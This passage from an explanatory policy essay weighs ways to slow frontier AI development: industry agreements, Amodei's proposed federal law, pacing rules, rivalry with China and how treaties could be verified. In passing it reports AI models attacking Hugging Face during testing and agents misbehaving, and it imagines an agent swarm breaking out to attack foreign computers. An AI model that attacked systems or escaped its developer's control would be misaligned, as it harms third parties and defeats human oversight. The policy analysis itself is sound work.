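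In the two successes, nearly everyone took part, there was little commercial rivalry, and a public body controlled something the members needed, whether research grants or permission to run a plant. AI has a few of the conditions that favor an agreement. There are only a handful of leading companies, the attack on Hugging Face frightened them, and a disaster at one would probably bring public anger and regulation on all of them, so in that sense they are hostages of each other too. But they compete for the same customers and researchers, and no American regulator can close a frontier company the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed Peach Bottom.

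INPO also never asked its members to produce less electricity. A well-run plant spends less time shut down, so better safety often made its owner money. An AI company that holds back a stronger model gives something up, so pacing is harder to agree on than good practice. Of the groups in the three precedents, only the biologists stopped work they wanted to do, and they needed to stop for less than a year.

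This suggests that the companies should start with inspections and shared standards, which resemble what INPO did and carry less antitrust risk than a joint pause. A short, narrow pause after a specific danger appears, like the one in 1974, also seems feasible if the companies can arrange it lawfully. Holding capability back for a year or two would be much harder. The companies could set up their own version of INPO, but they can't create a regulator with the power to shut them down, and at Peach Bottom the inspections achieved little until a regulator stepped in.

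## Could governments enforce a slowdown, given rivalry with China?

Governments can bind a company that never agreed to slow down, and they can punish one that speeds up again. In the earlier two-company example, racing earns each company an extra 3, whatever the other does. If racing brought an expected penalty of more than 3, a company would slow down even if it didn't fear a disaster. A company that does fear one would also benefit from the penalty, because it would know that its rival was being held back too.

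Amodei relies on this argument in his November essay. He writes that even if most frontier companies operate safely, "the defection of one company" is enough to endanger the public (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). But American law can't fine a Chinese company for what it trains in China, so arguments about regulating AI often turn into arguments about China.

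### The proposals of November 30

Amodei's outline for a federal law has five parts:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks each time it started training a frontier model or using one internally. It would also have to disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing.** Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would examine frontier models for dangers in biology, hacking and loss of control. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
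3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
5. **Pacing.** The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The power to block training and internal use is the biggest change, because a company can do a great deal with a model it never sells. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

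Most of the delay would have to come from the fifth part, which is also the vaguest. Lifland estimated that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by only about two months, but Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

Altman and Brockman's proposal for OpenAI combines "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" with proof of safeguards at each threshold. Amodei wants time to make models safe, so under his approach a company that had solved alignment could in principle go ahead. Altman and Brockman would still apply a limit because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", as VandeHei and Allen quote them.

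They don't want to end competition below that limit. OpenAI argues that commercial competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. His criticism is fair for now, since a limit without a number or an enforcer doesn't stop anyone, but a legislature could supply both.

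### Four ways to write a speed limit

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, has more detailed suggestions. It sets out four kinds of rule, roughly from the easiest to the hardest to run:

| Rule | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers | People can still find more efficient methods, so it is only a stopgap |
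| Fixed shares of computing power | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | It gains most of its time while models are still fairly weak |
| Older models only | AI research may use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Maximum risk | Each company stays below a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month | The estimates are subjective, and a hostile government could abuse them |

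The second rule is meant to deter companies from disguising capability work as safety research by making them publish the results and nearly all the code. A company that cheated would pay for the work and share the benefit with its rivals.

The third is a much longer version of Amodei's wait. It would also usually give the public a model before the company used it to build the next one, so outsiders would see what was coming.

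The AI Futures Project prefers the maximum-risk rule because it rewards a company for making its work safer as well as for slowing down. But the suggested limit is very high. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the total risk would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The AI Futures Project chose its example by assuming that an unrestrained race would carry a 75% risk, and that the United States could reduce this to about 40% while staying ahead of China.

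### What the law does now, and how soon it could change

No American law limits how fast AI may advance. California's SB 53, one of the strictest state laws, requires large developers to send officials a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. But the law sets no minimum safety standard, according to LawAI. Its threshold for reporting incidents is also so high that the attack on Hugging Face probably did not meet it.

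Sacks prefers product liability to government approval. Constantin notes that the European Union's strict liability rules for products, which cover software, start on December 9, 2026. An injured person will not have to prove that the maker was careless. Such rules give companies a reason to test what they sell, but much less reason to slow down training.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Senate leaders have promised comprehensive AI legislation. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto anything Congress passed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so the law would need many Republican votes. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans might vote for it, because they have seen that doing nothing is politically damaging.

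Even a willing Congress may be too slow. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares legislators to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The takeover of the internet he warned of in September could come as early as March 2027. A bill introduced in January would have to pass, survive a veto and have a working regulator in place within about two months to take effect before then.

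Some state lawmakers have asked the companies to act first. Senator Gounardes' *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* calls on frontier companies to negotiate a pacing framework immediately, with independent checks. The companies, however, are asking for legislation, and antitrust law may forbid the agreement these lawmakers want.

### When the US government held models back

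The federal government has already delayed AI models without a new law. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely soon after launching them, to comply with export controls. It restored access several weeks later, according to Nolan.

The administration said it was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and that Fable could return once Anthropic had fixed the problem. Mowshowitz, writing in *AI #173* on the seventh day of the suspension, thought a fix was impossible. He argued that a model that can write secure code must understand how code fails, so Anthropic could not remove its skill at attack and leave its skill at defence. He thought Anthropic could either stop blocking requests that draw on these skills or take away much of Fable's ability to program.

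Soon afterwards, officials decided that GPT-5.6 had abilities similar to those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic. OpenAI had to delay the full release and divide it into restricted tiers. The delay lasted at most about two months, because the restrictions began in June and one version, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on sale by late July.

These cases show that the government can hold back some of the world's most capable models within days, but they are poor examples of how to pace AI development. Nolan describes a policy with few rules and little transparency, applied to one company at a time. When one company's product is off the market for a month while its rival's stays on sale, that company can reasonably resent the regulator, and the rival has no reason to slow down.

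The restrictions also applied at the wrong stage to address fears of losing control. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that attacked Hugging Face in July during OpenAI's own tests, and limiting who could buy it did nothing to prevent this. Amodei's proposal to cover training and internal use partly answers this problem, and the proper process he requests would make sudden suspensions less likely.

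### Would a law favour the biggest companies?

Sacks calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture. He wrote that assessments and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when a company sells a single family of models. VandeHei and Allen report that he said such checks would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting.

The arithmetic supports his argument. If complying with the law cost $20 million a year, that would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 20% of revenue for a start-up that earns $100 million a year.

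Whether start-ups would have to pay depends on which models the law covers. In October, Sacks objected to a draft bill that would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. He said Anthropic had written it. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". Training the leading models now takes about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the bill's threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

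A rough calculation suggests that he is right about that threshold. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million and 10²⁷ cost about $1.4 billion. Plenty of start-ups can raise $14 million, and more will cross the threshold as chips get cheaper.

Raising the threshold to 10²⁷ would fix this but create another problem. If the computation needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations will match today's frontier in about four and a half years, or sooner if AI speeds up the research. Safety advocates also point out that small models can be dangerous, particularly those that people can download and strip of their safeguards. A threshold based on what a model can do would handle both problems better than one based on training computation, though testing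 a model to see whether it needs regulating also costs money.

The objection is strongest against the first three of Amodei's principles, which involve paperwork, tests and staff, and much weaker against the two that concern pace. A start-up with a small custom model would not have to wait 60 days, because its model would not be a significantly more capable frontier model. A speed limit would hold back Anthropic and OpenAI while smaller companies caught up.

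### Would China refuse to slow down?

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, rejected a slowdown on September 8. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", he said, according to Axios. If China pulled ahead in AI, he added, "nothing else matters". President Trump made the same point: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War*, 2026).

The argument against a slowdown based on rivalry with China has three premises: China would keep going if the United States slowed down, China is close enough behind to overtake it, and a Chinese lead would be worse than the danger of moving too fast. All three have to be roughly right for the conclusion to follow.

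The Chinese government's first response supports Bessent's view. TechRadar's article *Pacing the Frontier* reports that Beijing dismissed the September calls for a slowdown as coming from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interests.

But he was responding to an essay that called a Chinese lead a grave danger to the world and asked Washington to keep advanced chips away from China. A government could reject those views without rejecting every limit on AI. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis, Leicht and Singer (2026) say the reaction probably reflects geopolitics more than a permanent position, and may change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

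Other Chinese statements are more encouraging. In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier, told the World Economic Forum that nobody can press the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes work. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese scientists including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao joined Western colleagues in proposing "red lines" for AI. One would bar systems from copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval and help, which is close to Amodei's limit on full recursive self-improvement. A governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai has also studied Anthropic's proposal for a coordinated pause and noted the strict limits Anthropic put on it.

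None of these people promised that China would slow down, and the scientists don't speak for the government. Their statements show that a slowdown has some support in China, but not that it has enough. American officials have given China just as little reason to expect the United States to slow down. If Chinese officials reason as Bessent does, they will conclude that they can't pause because the Americans won't.

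### How far behind is China?

Amodei puts the American lead at six to twelve months at most. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says the top Chinese models trail by "several months or more". *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), published by the research group Forethought, also puts the lead in research and development at a few months.

These estimates compare models. The gap in computing power is much wider, at about nine to one by Parrack's estimate. The American government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Brookings lists those controls and a shortage of capital among the reasons Chinese companies have less computing power.

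One way they can make up for this is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*. By July, Anthropic was saying that distillation was helping Chinese rivals close the gap rapidly, according to Seth (2026) in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*.

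Anthropic predicts that in 2028 the United States will lead China in AI by 12 to 24 months if Washington closes loopholes in its chip controls and cracks down on distillation, and that the two countries will be close to parity otherwise. Anthropic has a motive to stress the threat from distillation, because it would profit from a crackdown on companies that copy its models, but the other leading American developers have condemned the practice too.

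Open-weight models complicate all of these figures. Several Chinese companies publish their weights, so anyone can run a model some months behind the frontier. If American companies slowed down, these free models would be closer to the best ones on sale. Customers might switch to them, which would cost the American companies revenue and make an American limit less effective. But published models also let American researchers see what their Chinese competitors can do.

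### How much delay does the lead buy?

Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only as far as the American lead allows. They could slow down more if Chinese progress slowed too. The AI Futures Project expects that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill and fewer advances to steal.

Suppose that each month of American delay also delays China by a fraction *k* of a month. The United States then loses only 1 − *k* months of its lead for each month it waits. A lead of *m* months therefore lasts for *m* / (1 − *k*) months of delay:

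| American lead | Delay if China's progress is independent (*k* = 0) | Delay if China loses half a month for each American month (*k* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 24 months | 24 months | 48 months |

If Chinese progress were independent of American progress, even a 12-month lead would allow only the lower end of the extra year or two that Amodei wants. If half of Chinese progress depended on American progress (*k* = ½), today's lead could allow the full two years. In both cases China would have caught up by the end of the delay, which Amodei would not accept, so the usable delay is shorter. Nobody has measured *k*. Better security would lower *k* because China would copy less, but it would also protect the lead.

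Parrack thinks the United States could slow down without falling behind China because it would keep its advantage in computing power. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which he estimates would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. That is roughly the square root of 3.5, and Cotra used the same square-root rule for research labour. A company that gave up some of its lead to work on safety could match the pace of Chinese research with only part of its chips, or pull ahead again.

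The United States could also run far more AI than China. If it had nine units of computing power for each one China had, and both countries used half a unit for research, the United States would have 8.5 units left and China would have half a unit. The United States could then run 17 times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces, even with models no better than China's.

He adds that racing also causes delays. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, halts after incidents and a cancelled release, and has had to notify more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. If pacing prevented some of these problems, it might not slow development much overall.

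One objection he considers is that China might pool its computing power while American companies could not. On his figures, four typical Chinese companies working together would have slightly more computing power than one leading American company. The American advantage would also shrink if export controls failed. It would be least reassuring if an algorithmic breakthrough let a country with few chips do the same work as a country with many. A country that can't buy chips has a strong incentive to look for such a breakthrough.

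### Is being overtaken worse than moving too fast?

Bessent's third premise gets the least scrutiny. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he calls Amodei's claim about the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would cover, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would turn into military domination. Factories, energy and alliances matter too. If AI becomes powerful enough to make those irrelevant, he writes, Americans can't assume that they will still control it.

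The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* similarly criticizes the origins of export controls. It argues that worry about anyone misusing advanced AI became worry about China, which American policymakers feared would gain "unspecified advantages" by developing the technology first.

There is also a serious case against a slowdown. Anthropic argues that whoever leads in AI can shape the rules for using it, and that democracies should therefore lead. An authoritarian government with the best AI could watch its citizens more closely and attack other countries' computers. If advances in AI speed up further advances, even a short lead might grow into a large one.

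The choice between racing and slowing down depends partly on how bad a Chinese lead would be compared with an AI catastrophe. Suppose that slowing down cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 5% but makes a Chinese lead 20 percentage points more likely. Racing is better only if a Chinese lead would be at least a quarter as bad as the catastrophe. Someone who fears permanent domination by a dictatorship might accept that, but someone who expects lost exports and influence would not, especially if the catastrophe is human extinction.

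Bessent's phrase "nothing else matters" leaves out the risk of losing control of AI. If an American company loses control of its AI, it won't help the United States much that the company was American. The same is true for China, so the two governments share an interest in preventing such a disaster even while they compete in other areas.

### What could the United States offer China?

Amodei wants both a deal with China and continued pressure on it. According to LawAI, the deal in his September essay would ban certain dangerous uses of AI, require tests before release and limit recursive self-improvement. It would also let the two countries pause together if the risks became too high. Meanwhile, the United States would restrict chip sales, crack down on distillation and tighten security at its own AI companies. In November he proposed blocking China's remote access to data centers, and wrote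 that combining such measures with carefully designed domestic regulation would give "the best of both worlds".

LawAI doubts that China would accept a deal while this pressure continued. With fewer chips, China's best chance of catching up is to find better algorithms, and AI could help it do that. A limit on automated research would take away this chance while leaving the American advantage in chips untouched, so China would be better off with no agreement.

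LawAI instead proposes that China accept limits on recursive self-improvement in exchange for the United States letting it buy chips on equal terms. The model is nuclear arms control, in which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted roughly equal forces because neither would agree to permanent inferiority. LawAI would keep the chip controls until there was a deal, since the United States needs them to bargain with.

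Selling chips to China as part of an agreement would have serious drawbacks. It would probably produce the near-parity that Anthropic warns against, and the United States could not take back delivered chips if China later broke the agreement. Selling the chips in instalments, with each delivery depending on successful inspections, would reduce the risk from a broken agreement. But if LawAI is right about what China would accept, American politicians who insist on a lasting advantage will not get a deal.

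Cooperation has started with a much smaller step, a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced during a Chinese state visit in September 2026. Amodei welcomed it in his November essay. If a swarm of agents broke out of an American company and attacked Chinese computers, officials could explain that it was an accident before anyone mistook it for an act of war. A hotline doesn't limit what either side builds. The one set up between Washington and Moscow in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, didn't either, and the first treaty limiting the two countries' long-range missiles came nine years later.

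On November 30 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a broader, global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. The Prime Minister's Office says Britain will seek this "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. China and the United States both belong to the G20, which makes it a sensible place to start. Hassabis endorsed the call, according to VandeHei and Allen.

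The compact would not limit the pace of AI development. Nearly every government could sign a statement that humans should control AI, even governments that disagree about whether humans are losing that control. The compact's rules on disclosure and independent checks could matter more than this principle, because a later limit on pace would need both.

### How could countries check on each other?

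Amodei accepts that any agreement with authoritarian governments must take the difficulty of verification seriously. Leicht and Singer call the science of verification "nascent" and say it is not yet clear what is technically possible.

Large training runs are the easiest thing to detect. A run of 10²⁷ operations in 90 days would need about 320,000 of the chips in the earlier calculation. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw about 450 megawatts, as much as a medium-sized power station produces. Satellite images can show buildings and power lines on that scale. A run of 10²⁵ operations in the same time would need only about 3,200 chips, drawing 4.5 megawatts, and a country could hide them in an ordinary industrial building.

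Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing. Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard University, described one method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

1. Each chip occasionally saves a record of the model it is training.
2. The developer keeps a log of the whole training run.
3. Inspectors take a sample of chips and rerun parts of the training, to check that the log matches the saved records.
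4. Governments track sales of advanced chips, so that a country can't build up a secret supply.

Sampling chips works well for detecting large violations. If 1% of the chips in a declared data center are doing forbidden work, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Inspectors can't sample a data center they don't know about, so the method depends on tracking chips. Tracking is feasible for new chips, because very few factories can make them, but much harder for chips already sold or smuggled.

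A limit on self-improvement is harder to check than a limit on training, because a model helping to design its successor uses the same chips and electricity as one answering customers' questions. An embedded evaluator who can read the company's messages and logs could detect a difference that a satellite couldn't, but neither government seems likely to give the other's inspectors that kind of access soon.

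The success of earlier arms agreements depended partly on whether compliance could be checked. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections, and the Soviet Union, which had helped to write it, secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for years afterwards. The first agreement on long-range missiles, signed the same year, limited launchers because satellites could count them. Inspectors first entered missile bases in 1988, under a later treaty. An AI agreement that developed in the same order would cover very large training runs first and automated research last, although Amodei most wants to slow down automated research.
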